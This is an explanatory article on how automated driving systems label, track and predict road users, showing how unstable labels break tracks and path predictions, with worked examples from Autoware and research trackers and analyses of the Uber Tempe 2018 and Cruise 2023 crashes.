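# Label stability in learned perception: object tracking, driving decisions and safety-case evidence

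## How an automated vehicle labels, tracks and predicts other road users

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform a road vehicle's entire driving task while engaged. To steer and brake around other road users, it uses a list of objects that it updates many times a second. Each object on the list has a position, a size and a label, which is the class that a detector assigns to it, such as vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or unknown. The detector is usually a neural network trained on examples of these classes, and it can give the same physical object different labels at different moments. A switch from one label to another is called a label change, and label stability is the degree to which an object keeps one label while the sensors observe it.

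Other software uses an object's label, so in some designs a label change ends the record of how the object has been moving, or stops the path-prediction software from using that record. The system may then treat a walking person as stationary, as happened before a test vehicle killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

Most systems run detection, tracking, prediction and planning in that order. Planning chooses the vehicle's own path and speed. Sun (2025), in *Building Towards End-to-End Machine Learning Autonomy*, describes the tracker at Motional, a developer of driverless cars, and places tracking between detection and prediction.

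### Detection

Suppose a woman walks across a crosswalk at 1.4 metres per second while an automated car approaches at 10 metres per second. Perception software turns data from the car's cameras, radar and lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses) into a world model, which is typically a list of the road users and other movable things around the vehicle (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021, *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*).

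The detector works on one frame, or sensor snapshot, at a time. For the woman it outputs a box, a label and a confidence score. *3D Multi-Object Tracking* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents a tracker built as a simple baseline for the field, in which a detection consists of eight numbers: three for the centre of the box, three for its length, width and height, one for its heading and one for confidence. None of these gives speed, so even an accurate detection doesn't show whether a person is walking or standing still. Speed has to be worked out by comparing frames.

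An object's label can affect its estimated geometry. Autoware, an open-source driving system, fits a box, a cylinder or a convex outline to a cluster of lidar points depending on the label. The same points can therefore yield a different size and centre when the label changes.

### Tracking by detection

A track is the tracker's running record of one object's identity, estimated position and velocity, and past observations. *SDVTracker* describes most recent work as using tracking by detection, in which a detector finds objects at each time step and the tracker links these detections across time. The tracker of Weng and colleagues performs this whole cycle with few components.

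It begins with a prediction. A Kalman filter, a method dating from 1960, holds an estimate of each object's state together with a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. Weng and colleagues add three velocity components to the eight numbers of the detection and take the velocity to be constant between frames, so that

predicted position = last position + velocity per frame.

At ten frames a second the woman should turn up 0.14 metres further along in each frame.

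A tracker often uses an object's label to choose its motion model. Autoware's *multi_object_tracker* has separate motion models for pedestrians, for bicycles and motorcycles, for cars and for unknown objects. A tracker can also run several models on one object at once and weight their predictions by confidence, as *SDVTracker* does.

The tracker then decides which new detection belongs to which existing track, a step called association. It builds a matrix with a row for each track and a column for each detection, and fills each cell with a mismatch score that is low when the predicted and detected boxes agree. One common score is based on intersection over union, the volume that two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. Another is the distance between their centres. *Probabilistic 3D Multi-Object Tracking for Autonomous Driving* (2020) instead uses the Mahalanobis distance,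 which scales the gap between prediction and detection by the filter's uncertainty. A gap of one metre therefore counts for more when a person has been in plain view than when they have just been behind a van.

An assignment algorithm, in most of these trackers the Hungarian method of 1955, pairs tracks with detections so that the total mismatch, here measured as distance, is as small as possible. Matching the closest pair first can give a larger total. Suppose the woman's track lies 0.3 metres from detection 1 and 0.5 metres from detection 2, while a second pedestrian's track lies 0.4 metres from detection 1 and 1.2 metres from detection 2. Matching the woman to detection 1 first leaves the second pedestrian with detection 2, for a total of 1.5 metres. Matching the woman to detection 2 and the second pedestrian to detection 1 gives a total of 0.9 metres.

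The tracker then discards pairs that are too far apart, and the distance limit can also depend on the label. On KITTI, a public set of recorded drives, Weng and colleagues got their best results with a limit of 1 metre for pedestrians and 6 metres for cyclists. On a second dataset, nuScenes, they used 10 metres for every class, so whether the limit depends on the label is a matter of tuning. Other trackers have a class gate, which forbids matching a detection to a track with a different label. Autoware has a softer version, a table of permitted pairings. By default, a pedestrian detection may join a bicycle or motorcycle track, but not a track labelled car or unknown. Further tables limit the object's ground area, to 2 square metres for a pedestrian detection on a pedestrian track and 12.1 for a car detection on a car track.

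After association the filter corrects each matched track. Weng and colleagues describe the result as a weighted average of prediction and detection. In one dimension:

new position = predicted position + K × (detected position − predicted position)

K is the variance of the prediction divided by the sum of the variances of the prediction and the detection, so it lies between 0 and 1, and a noisy detection moves the estimate little. The filter corrects velocity in the same step. If the woman keeps appearing ahead of her predicted position, the filter raises her estimated speed over successive frames until the predicted and detected positions agree. The accuracy of that speed therefore depends on the series of detections used to estimate it.

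A detection that matches no existing track may be a new object or noise. The confirmation count is the number of frames in which a candidate must be matched before the tracker accepts it as a track. The track lifetime is the number of frames for which the tracker keeps a track that has stopped matching any detection. Weng and colleagues set the confirmation count to three frames and the track lifetime to two, and tested other values on cars in KITTI. Cutting the confirmation count to one raised false detections from 365 to 797, and raising it to five increased missed objects from 788 to 988. Cutting the lifetime to one frame increased breaks in tracks from 15 to 43, and extending it to three raised false detections from 365 to 503. Their tracker starts each new track with a velocity of zero, even if the object is moving.

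These rules vary between systems. By default, Autoware keeps an unmatched track for 1.0 second, whereas two KITTI frames last 0.2 seconds. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019), which introduced the Waymo Open Dataset, describes a baseline tracker that replaces both counts with a running score between 0 and 3. Each match adds the detection's confidence and each miss subtracts 0.3, so a track with a long record of matches survives more missed frames than a new one. According to Sun, a learned tracker at Motional now handles association, motion estimation, and the creation and deletion of tracks. It can keep a track longer while the object is hidden. Sun argues that a Kalman filter, which carries forward only its latest state, fails in some cases of occlusion and detection error. The post gives no measurements for the comparison.

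### Path prediction and planning

Path prediction uses an object's label, its history and the road layout to estimate where the object will go next. Autoware's *map_based_prediction* module requires the label. It predicts that cars, buses and trucks will follow the lanes on the map, and it uses their stored positions to detect lane changes. For pedestrians and bicycles near a crosswalk, it predicts paths across the road. Away from crosswalks, it predicts that a person will move in a straight line. A change of label can therefore change where the module predicts an object will go, even if the object's position and velocity stay the same.

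The prediction depends just as much on velocity. If the woman is moving, the module outputs one path, toward the exit ahead of her. If her track shows her as stopped, it outputs two, one to each side of the road, because nothing then indicates which way she means to go. The predictor may have no velocity for an object labelled unknown, because Autoware's tracker estimates it but does not export it unless the operator changes a setting.

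Some predictors replace these hand-written rules with a neural network but use similar inputs. Autoware offers one that takes tracked objects and the map. Researchers are still studying how much of such a network should be specific to each class of road user. *Road User Specific Trajectory Prediction in Mixed Traffic Using Map Data* (Boekema, Moustafa and colleagues, 2025) examines this question using recordings with many pedestrians and cyclists.

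The planner then decides whether to stop. Autoware's *Crosswalk* module has a separate switch for each of four labels (unknown, pedestrian, bicycle and motorcycle) that determines whether the car yields to objects with that label. If the switch is on, the module compares how long the car and the object will each take to reach the point where their paths meet. With the margins in the documentation's example, the car continues only if it will arrive more than 4 seconds before the object or more than 13 seconds after it.

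If the woman is 2.8 metres from that point and the car is 30 metres from it, she needs 2 seconds to reach it and the car needs 3, so the car stops. If her track were new and showed only 0.2 metres per second, she would appear to need 14 seconds, and the same rule would let the car go first. Autoware's path predictor limits this error by applying a minimum speed to crosswalk users. But the crosswalk module also has an option to ignore new stopped objects at crosswalks with traffic lights. The developers added it because the detector can mistake a tree or pole for a pedestrian, or tracking can fail in a crowd, and either error can produce a "new" pedestrian and a sudden stop. With the option on, a real pedestrian whose track has just restarted at zero velocity could also be ignored.

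Safety margins also depend on the label. When the car slows to pass an obstacle, Autoware can apply different settings for each type of obstacle, and for moving and static obstacles within each type. In its stopping module, users can set a separate lateral limit for unknown objects. Autoware's *planning tuning* guide shows how to reduce the side clearance for one class only, with an example that reduces it from 0.5 to 0.3 metres for cars.

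### Why a label changes when the object does not

Hoss and colleagues divide the errors of a world model into three types. The system may estimate a road user's state wrongly (their speed, for example), miss them altogether, or misclassify them (a pedestrian as a cyclist, for example). Label changes fall under classification, but many of their causes also produce the other two types of error.

The most obvious cause of a label change is poor sensor data. A parked car may hide the woman's legs, or she may be so far away that she covers only a few pixels and a handful of lidar points. As she comes closer or steps into the open, the detector receives different data and may output a different class. *In Pursuit of Many* (Bashar, Islam and colleagues, 2022), a survey of tracking research, lists occlusion, small objects, bad light and unstable detection scores among the field's persistent difficulties.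 The survey focuses on lost detections and confused identities, but it is a modest inference that the same degraded data also makes the class label less stable.

Some categories overlap. A person pushing a bicycle has the outline of both a pedestrian and a bicycle, and the wheels may dominate the image from the side but be barely visible from the front. Unless annotators labelled such cases in the training data by one rule, the network has not learned a consistent label for them. Large vehicles are a milder case. Autoware's developers note that trucks and buses are hard to distinguish from passenger cars and "are not stable", so they run the motion models for both kinds of vehicle together.

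A camera detector may also label an object a cyclist while a lidar detector labels it a pedestrian. The label on the list then depends on which input arrived last or which one the software prioritizes. Autoware's tracker accepts up to twelve detection inputs and has a flag for each that sets whether its classification is trusted.

Finally, a detector typically computes a score for every class and outputs the class with the highest score. If the woman scores 0.48 as a pedestrian and 0.46 as a bicycle in one frame, and the reverse in the next, her label changes although each score has moved by only 0.02. A minimum score can also make the label unstable. If the cut-off is 0.47, a small drop in her higher score is enough for the detector to label her as an unknown object.

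Some label changes are correct. A cyclist who gets off and walks becomes a pedestrian for most driving purposes, so a detector that kept outputting "bicycle" would be stable but wrong. A tester needs a reference record of what the object was at each moment to distinguish correct changes from errors, because a count of label changes includes both.

Two detectors that each label a pedestrian correctly in 90 frames out of 100 have the same frame-by-frame accuracy, but they can also differ in label stability. If the first makes its ten errors in a single run in the middle, its label changes twice, while if the second makes them one at a time, with correct frames between, its label changes twenty times. A tracker with a strict class gate then faces ten times as many interruptions from the second detector. The first detector's errors are hazardous too, because at ten frames a second they give the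 pedestrian the wrong motion model and the wrong likely path for a full second.

### What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It consists of claims, arguments that explain why each claim follows, and evidence such as test results. UL 4600 is a voluntary safety standard for autonomous products. According to Hoss and colleagues, its voting draft sets out claims that the manufacturer must support with arguments and evidence, but it does not specify how to carry out the perception tests.

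For the woman on the crosswalk, a small piece of a safety case could run as follows.

- **Claim:** within its operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its developer designed it), the ADS yields to pedestrians on crosswalks even when their labels change.
- **Argument:** yielding in time depends on a predicted path, the path depends on the person's estimated velocity, and the tracker keeps that velocity through a label change.
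- **Evidence:** replays of recorded crossings, with a count of the pedestrians whose labels changed and of those whose tracks then lost their velocity.

The draft that Hoss and colleagues reviewed requires at least the rates of false negatives (objects the system misses) and false positives (objects it reports that are not there) to support the broader claim that perception performs acceptably. It also permits other relevant metrics. If a test checks only whether the system found each object, a pedestrian detected in every frame but given four successive labels counts as neither a false negative nor a false positive.

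## Accident investigations: Tempe 2018 and later cases

The automated test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until it hit her, so she would not have counted as a missed object. But its software never labelled her a pedestrian, and it did not predict that she would walk into the vehicle's lane.

The crash happened at 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018 on North Mill Avenue, a dry, street-lit road with a speed limit of 45 mph. The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own developmental automated driving system (ADS), and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The pedestrian, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across the northbound lanes about 116 metres from the nearest crosswalk.

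The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the vehicle's data from Uber and built a timeline from a playback of the sensor records. The timeline appears in the agency's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and in its *Vehicle Automation Report*, which covers the software in more detail.

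### The last 5.6 seconds

The ADS could label an object a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant an unknown object. In the table, "left through lane" means the lane next to the SUV's.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not on the SUV's path | Detected her for the first time and estimated her speed |
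| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Static | Treated her as a new object with no history and no velocity |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Static | Relabelled her and ignored her earlier positions |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the left through lane | Used her history since the last change and a vehicle's usual goal |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other (lidar) | Alternating between static and along the left through lane | Lost her history at each change |
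| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Static | Relabelled her and ignored her earlier positions |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the left through lane | Used her history since the last change and a bicycle's usual goal |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other (lidar) | Static, partly in the SUV's lane | Planned to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the SUV's lane, fully on its path | Found the steering plan impossible, recognised an emergency and suppressed braking |
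| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the SUV's lane, fully on its path | Ended the suppression, sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Disengaged when the operator took the steering wheel |

The timeline contains five label changes outside the alternating period, and NTSB investigators say only that there were "several" within it. The vehicle lost a little speed before the final second because the ADS was slowing for a right turn at the next intersection, not responding to the pedestrian. The ADS had made that plan 3.6 seconds before impact. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the collision.

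The radar had already estimated the pedestrian's speed when the lidar first detected her at 5.2 seconds, but the ADS treated the lidar detection as a new object. It therefore had no past positions to calculate a velocity from, and for the next second it classified her as an unknown object and predicted that she would stay where she was. According to the NTSB, the ADS combined its sensors under a priority scheme that favoured some tracking methods over others and also took account of how recent each observation was. The agency does not explain why the radar's estimate was lost. Because the sensor and the label changed at the same moment, this first loss can't be attributed to the label change alone.

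### Why the system did not expect her to cross

The ADS predicted an object's path from its label and its recorded positions. The label usually supplied a goal. For example, a vehicle in a travel lane would normally be expected to follow that lane. Each time the label changed, the ADS stopped using the positions recorded under the old label and had to build a new history.

The ADS assigned no goal to an object labelled "other". It treated the object's current position as fixed and counted the object as a possible obstacle only if that position was directly on the SUV's path. The ADS could therefore stop counting a person in the next lane as a possible obstacle, even as she walked towards the SUV's lane, because the detector could not classify her.

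The Tempe crash involved history loss, meaning that the system stopped using an object's past positions. It may not have involved a track reset, in which the tracker ends one track and starts another for the same object. The NTSB states that the ADS continued to track the pedestrian until the crash, but its analysis also describes the ADS as perceiving her as a new object after each label change. Both statements can be true if the tracker kept following her while the path predictor ignored her past positions. The published reports do not show whether she kept the same identity number throughout.

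The ADS did not assign an explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk either, but it could still correctly predict a midblock crossing from a person's observed velocity if it detected the person continually and kept labelling them a pedestrian. In Tempe, the label was neither correct nor stable.

A stable label would not have been enough on its own. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the label stayed at "bicycle", and the ADS was again using the positions it had recorded since the last change. It still predicted that the pedestrian would travel along the left lane, although she was walking across it. At 1.4 metres per second, a person would move 1.4 metres sideways in that time. Either a second of history was too little for the predictor, or the usual goal assigned to a bicycle outweighed the motion recorded by the lidar. The NTSB does not give the weights, and it cautions that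 path prediction depended on many factors that its table leaves out. Keeping the full history would therefore have helped only if observed movement could override the path predicted from the label.

Every label change in the table removed the history, but not every change produced a static prediction. At 1.2 seconds, the ADS relabelled the pedestrian a bicycle, immediately assigned it a goal and predicted a path in the SUV's lane.

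### When braking had to begin

Uber had limited the ADS to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared and a jerk of 5 metres per second cubed. Jerk is the rate at which deceleration builds up, so the second limit prevented the ADS from applying full braking immediately. The NTSB gives both limits but no stopping distance, so the calculation below works it out from a speed of 44.6 mph, or 19.94 metres per second.

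- Braking takes 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach its limit. In that time the SUV travels 19.94 × 1.4 − 5 × 1.4³ ÷ 6 = 25.6 metres.
- It loses 4.9 metres per second during the build-up, which leaves 15.04.
- From there it needs another 15.04² ÷ (2 × 7) = 16.2 metres to stop.

The total is 41.8 metres. The SUV covered that distance in 2.1 seconds at its original speed, so it had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact to stop short of the pedestrian. The stop itself would have taken about 3.5 seconds. Because the SUV was already slowing for its turn, it was slightly closer to her at each moment than a constant speed implies, and the deadline calculated from the recorded speeds is nearer 2.2 seconds before impact. Any delay in the brakes would make it earlier still. However, a full stop may not have been necessary, since a slower SUV would have given her more time to clear the lane.

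The NTSB also gives a figure of 2.1 seconds for a different quantity, the time the SUV would take to stop from 44 mph when braking at 0.92 g, the average deceleration that Tempe police judged possible at the site.

Between 3.8 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the ADS's predictions alternated between an object standing in the next lane and one travelling along that lane. Neither prediction called for braking. The bicycle label settled at 2.5 seconds, about 0.3 seconds before the last point at which the ADS could have stopped within its own limits. The prediction was still wrong at that point. The ADS recognised the impending collision at 1.2 seconds, about a second too late.

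By the deadline, the lidar had been detecting her for about three seconds. A predictor that used all those positions would have had a much longer record of her movement across the road than the fragments available after each label change. This is the strongest reason to think that losing her position history mattered in Tempe, although it is weakened by the system's wrong prediction from the one-second period when her label was stable.

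### The other causes

The software made no provision for people who cross away from crosswalks, and its path predictor did not include such crossings among a pedestrian's possible goals. Yet Uber's test vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. Uber also trained operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that simulated jaywalkers. The NTSB attributes both the wrong path and the missing pedestrian label to the software's failure to account for jaywalking, but it does not explain how the absence of a crosswalk would affect the label.

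The ADS suppressed braking later in the sequence. If avoiding a collision required more than the permitted deceleration or jerk, the ADS held back its braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had introduced this delay to keep false alarms from causing extreme manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. If it still could not avoid a collision within the limits when the delay ended, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to soften an impact.

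In Tempe, the delay probably affected the severity of the collision more than whether it happened. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the ADS had begun braking 1.2 seconds before impact and kept within both limits, it would still have hit the pedestrian at 30 to 35 mph, compared with the recorded 39 mph. The limits mattered more than the delay at that point, because a stop from 43.2 mph at 0.92 g takes about 21 metres, roughly the distance that remained, if the brakes reach full force at once.

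Volvo's own emergency braking could use more of the SUV's braking capacity, but it was switched off whenever the automated driving system was engaged. Volvo and Uber regarded the two systems as incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not resolve conflicting commands. After the crash, Volvo simulated its system with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The system would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 variations, the SUV slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed. According to the NTSB, the British organisation Thatcham Research also recreated the crash on a closed course, using a dummy pushing a bicycle, and found that a standard XC90 avoided the dummy or slowed substantially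 before hitting it.

The operator was watching a television programme on her phone. She looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the time the SUV was moving, and she was looking down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. NTSB investigators concluded that the streetlights lit the pedestrian's path well enough, and that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and react in time to prevent the crash.

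Uber's management had also removed safeguards. In the autumn of 2017 it replaced two operators per vehicle with one, and it rarely reviewed the cabin video that could have revealed phone use. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* records that the Advanced Technologies Group had a technical system safety team but no standalone operational safety division, safety manager or formal safety plan.

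The NTSB gives the probable cause as the vehicle operator's failure to monitor the driving environment and the ADS because she was visually distracted by her personal phone throughout the trip. It lists three contributing factors at Uber: inadequate safety risk assessment procedures, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate mechanisms for addressing automation complacency, the tendency to monitor an automated system less carefully than it requires. It attributes all three to an inadequate safety culture. The NTSB also cites the impaired pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

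The probable cause statement does not mention label changes. They come up in a separate finding that Uber did not adequately manage the risk from its system's known kinds of limitation, including its inability to classify the pedestrian and predict her path. The agency expected a system still in development to make such errors and judged Uber mainly on whether other safeguards would catch them. The probable cause statement therefore does not rank the loss of tracking history against the other technical faults.

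### Uber's fix and its re-simulation

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed the path predictor to use all of an object's previous locations, even after its label changed. An object's possible goals still depended on its label, but a pedestrian's goals now included crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

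Uber also changed how the ADS combined its sensor data, ended the one-second suppression and allowed emergency braking to reduce the severity of a collision. It kept Volvo's emergency braking active while the ADS was driving, and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. If the deceleration limit stayed at 7 metres per second squared, the higher jerk limit shortens the stopping distance calculated above from 42 to 32 metres and moves the deadline from 2.1 to 1.6 seconds before impact.

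At the investigators' request, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. Uber reported that this version correctly labelled the pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross into the SUV's path, and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. Uber concluded that the new software would have prevented the crash.

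This result can't show how much of the improvement came from keeping an object's history through label changes. The NTSB notes that the tested version contained the changes it describes "as well as other changes", and the company ran the simulation itself. The old software never labelled the pedestrian correctly, so the new version must also have differed in how it classified her, whether through its sensor processing, its detector or something else. Once the ADS labelled her a pedestrian and could give her the goal of crossing, her label may not have changed again. Keeping her history might then have contributed very little to the decision to brake. It might also have mattered a great deal, if the system had first labelled her something else and kept her earlier positions when the label changed. The published result doesn't include the sequence of labels that would settle the question.

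To isolate the feature's effect, Uber would have had to replay the same recording through the old software three times: with only the history rule changed, with only the new pedestrian goal added, and with both. Even then, a single crash would be a narrow basis for a general claim. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it ended the suppression, but its cars were then driving at up to 25 mph, while the Tempe SUV had been travelling at almost 45 mph.

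### The Cruise collision of October 2023

In a later crash, a system lost track of a pedestrian it had labelled correctly. On 2 October 2023 a human-driven Nissan hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise (2024) published a redacted technical report by Exponent, an engineering consultancy it had hired, in a filing to California's utilities regulator. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the events in that report into a single timeline.

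The Cruise car detected the pedestrian 38.3 seconds before it hit her. It labelled her a pedestrian and gave her a track number, which she still had when the Nissan hit her, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. According to the Exponent report in the Cruise filing, the car detected, labelled and tracked her consistently until shortly after that first collision. From 4.8 seconds before the Cruise impact, the car's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the ADS did not account for that possibility, even though its labels and tracks were stable at that point.

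The later events in Koopman's timeline happened within two seconds:

- At 2.0 seconds before impact, the car dropped her track. Labelling and tracking then continued intermittently.
- At 0.78 seconds, she entered the car's lane about 21.5 feet ahead. Braking at that moment would have avoided her completely.
- At 0.3 seconds, the car labelled her a pedestrian correctly for the last time.
- At 0.25 seconds, it sent steering and braking commands because it had detected occupied space ahead. It hit her at 18.6 mph.

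According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the car accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan. That describes the period before the Nissan hit her, but not the last two seconds before the Cruise car hit her.

Koopman argues that the car behaved as if it had forgotten the pedestrian, and should not have, given that another vehicle had just hit her a few feet away. Cruise staff dismissed the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact as "unrealistic". Their objection has some merit, because the Nissan had abruptly changed her speed and direction, so her earlier walking pace was a poor guide to where she would go next. But a system can discard an outdated velocity and still retain the fact that a person is close by. That would have been a reason to slow down before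 she reached the car's lane, even if the ADS could not predict her exact path.

In Tempe, the label changes came first, and the path predictor then ignored the pedestrian's earlier positions by design. In San Francisco, a collision came before the trouble with labelling and tracking. The timeline lists the two problems together without establishing that one caused the other, so the case documents a lost track but does not show that a label change caused the loss of history.

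The two systems also handled unknown objects differently. Uber's ADS disregarded an "other" object unless it was directly in the SUV's path. For collision response, Cruise's ADS treated every object as a vulnerable road user unless it had identified the object as a motor vehicle or other large object, so pedestrians and unlabelled objects were both included. The car could therefore still brake for occupied space after losing the pedestrian label, but it did so too late. After the impact, the ADS briefly detected the pedestrian's legs but neither labelled nor tracked them. It also misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over 0.05 seconds after stopping.

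Cruise's recall of 950 vehicles concerned this last stage. Cruise filed the recall notice on 7 November 2023. As quoted by NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, the notice describes a collision detection subsystem that could make the car pull over after a crash when it should have stayed where it was, for example after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground. The quoted description does not attribute the defect to a label change or a lost track.

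### What case reports can and cannot show

A case report can show that a failure is possible and how it happened, if investigators have the system's internal records. In the Tempe crash, the logged labels and predicted paths showed that the software had repeatedly ignored the pedestrian's earlier positions, while a video would have shown only that the SUV failed to brake. Investigators can also use these records to check timing, since a label change matters less to a crash if the vehicle could no longer have stopped by then.

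Case reports cannot show how often this happens. The Tempe timeline covers 5.6 seconds of a single trip on a route that Uber's vehicles drove routinely. Labels may have changed on many of the other trips without consequence, because nobody was crossing, the operator took over or the next prediction was correct. The NTSB also lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's vehicles in autonomous mode, including 33 in which another vehicle hit the test vehicle. Because the list records physical contact, it cannot be used to count the pedestrians whose tracking history was lost without harm to them.

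The companies involved also influence what outsiders learn. Uber supplied the Tempe data, and one of its managers belonged to the NTSB group that examined the automation. Cruise commissioned the Exponent report and published it with redactions. Koopman recommends assuming that the Cruise documents present the most favourable picture possible, because the company wanted to regain the trust of regulators and the public.

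Recall notices are narrower still, because they describe the defect that a manufacturer has agreed to correct. A search of them for unstable labels would miss Cruise's notice, although the car had labelled the pedestrian only intermittently in the two seconds before it hit her.

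## Analysis of tracking algorithms: how a label change breaks a track

In Tempe, Uber's path predictor ignored a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever her label changed. Other designs can lose those positions one step earlier, in the tracker. An engineer can find such weaknesses before a crash by following a label change through the tracker's rules frame by frame. Most of the trackers below come from research papers. Several follow objects in camera images, so they measure velocity in pixels per frame, but they create, match and delete tracks in much the same way as lidar trackers.

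The table shows what happens to a confirmed track when the label changes and stays changed. It assumes that the tracker starts new tracks at zero velocity.

| Design | Identity | Velocity | Uncertainty | Confirmation status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class gate, or a separate tracker for each class | The object gets a new identity while the old track runs on without detections | Zero in the new track | High in the new track, growing in the old one | The new track starts unconfirmed |
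| New motion model for each label | Kept | Zero, unless the software copies the old value | Back to its starting value | Usually kept |
| Duplicate boxes with different labels | One object may have two identities | Jumps if the track switches between boxes | Too low, because the filter treats the jumps as ordinary noise | The duplicate may also become confirmed |
| Path predictor that drops history | Kept | Correct in the tracker, but the predictor may not use it | Unchanged in the tracker | Kept |

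### Class gates and separate trackers

A class gate can prevent a tracker from matching the wrong objects. StrongSORT, a tracker for camera images, ignores labels when it matches detections to tracks. *Multiple Object Detection and Tracking in Panoramic Videos for Cycling Safety Analysis* (2024) reports that StrongSORT can match the wrong objects when objects of different classes alternate at close range. The paper's modified version gives any pairing of different classes an arbitrarily large mismatch score, so the tracker never accepts it, except for similar classes such as cars and trucks or bicycles and motorcycles. These examples don't include pedestrians and bicycles. If the exceptions don't cover that pair, and the detector changes the label of a person pushing a bicycle from pedestrian to bicycle, the gate blocks the match even when the new box lies exactly where the tracker predicted.

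*Quasi-Dense Similarity Learning for Multiple Object Tracking* (2020) describes a label change breaking a track in BDD100K, a public set of driving videos. The detector labels a person on a bicycle "rider" until something hides the bicycle, then changes the label to "pedestrian". The paper's tracker, QDTrack, only matches objects of the same class, so it fails to follow the person. The paper describes wrong classes as a less frequent problem than missed and false detections.

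QDTrack's settings can make such a gap longer. A detection needs a score above 0.5 to continue a track but above 0.8 to start one. A pedestrian detection with a score of 0.6 could extend an existing pedestrian track, but it can't start a new one after the gate has blocked it from the rider track. The rider track stays in memory for 10 frames without a detection, and no new track begins until a pedestrian detection scores above 0.8.

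Li, Danelljan and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking Every Thing in the Wild*, measured how much a class gate worsens tracking by adding one to a tracker that matched objects by appearance alone. For each correctly located box, their association score is the number of correct links to other boxes divided by the total of correct, wrong and missing links. On BDD100K, which has eight classes, the gate lowered the average score from 52.0 to 48.9. On TAO, where they evaluated 302 classes and the detector therefore had more ways to confuse one object with another, the score fell from 33.5 to 27.4.

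The drop in score with a gate also varies between classes. On BDD100K, the ungated tracker scored 48.1 for riders, while QDTrack, which has a gate, scored 39.6. For pedestrians, the scores were 47.0 and 46.8. The two trackers also located riders with different accuracy, so the gate may not explain the whole difference. The larger drop for riders still fits the rider example, since hiding a bicycle removes most of what distinguishes a rider from a pedestrian.

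The same detections can produce a broken track in one tracker and a complete track in another. *Towards Generalizable Multi-Object Tracking* (2024) compares two trackers on a video of a red bus. The older one, GHOST, breaks the track and gives the bus a new identity. The paper attributes the new identity to the detector misclassifying the bus. The paper's own tracker follows the bus throughout.

Some systems run a separate tracker for each class instead of adding a gate. The result is the same, because a detection labelled "bicycle" never reaches the pedestrian tracker. The pedestrian track gets no detection, and the bicycle tracker starts a second track for the same person.

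### CORT's example of a car labelled a bus

Separate assignment saves computing time, and *CORT* (Cittadini, De Siena and Buttazzo, 2024) proposes it for small onboard computers. The number of steps in the Hungarian method grows with the cube of the number of objects, so six objects in one matrix need about 6³ = 216 steps, while three matrices of two objects each need 3 × 2³ = 24.

The paper also gives an example of an unstable label. The tracker is following all five objects in view. Two frames later, the detector labels a red car as a bus, and three frames after that, it labels the car correctly again.

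- **One common assignment:** the car's track has no detection, and the "bus" detection has no track. The matrix must stay square, so it grows from 5 × 5 to 6 × 6. The extra row holds a tentative bus track and the extra column holds dummy values for the unmatched car.
- **Per-class assignment:** the extra row goes into the bus matrix and the dummy column into the car matrix. If the five objects were three cars and two buses, the tracker would need two 3 × 3 matrices, with 18 cells in total instead of 36.

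Cittadini and colleagues conclude that per-class assignment handles the error with fewer operations. In their example, common assignment fails to match the "bus" box to the car's track, but a label change alone does not explain that failure. The car is still where the tracker expects it, so a common assignment that compares only positions would normally make the match and continue the track, which per-class assignment cannot do. They count the cells to be filled but not the identities or velocities lost, so their comparison omits the main disadvantage of splitting the assignment by class.

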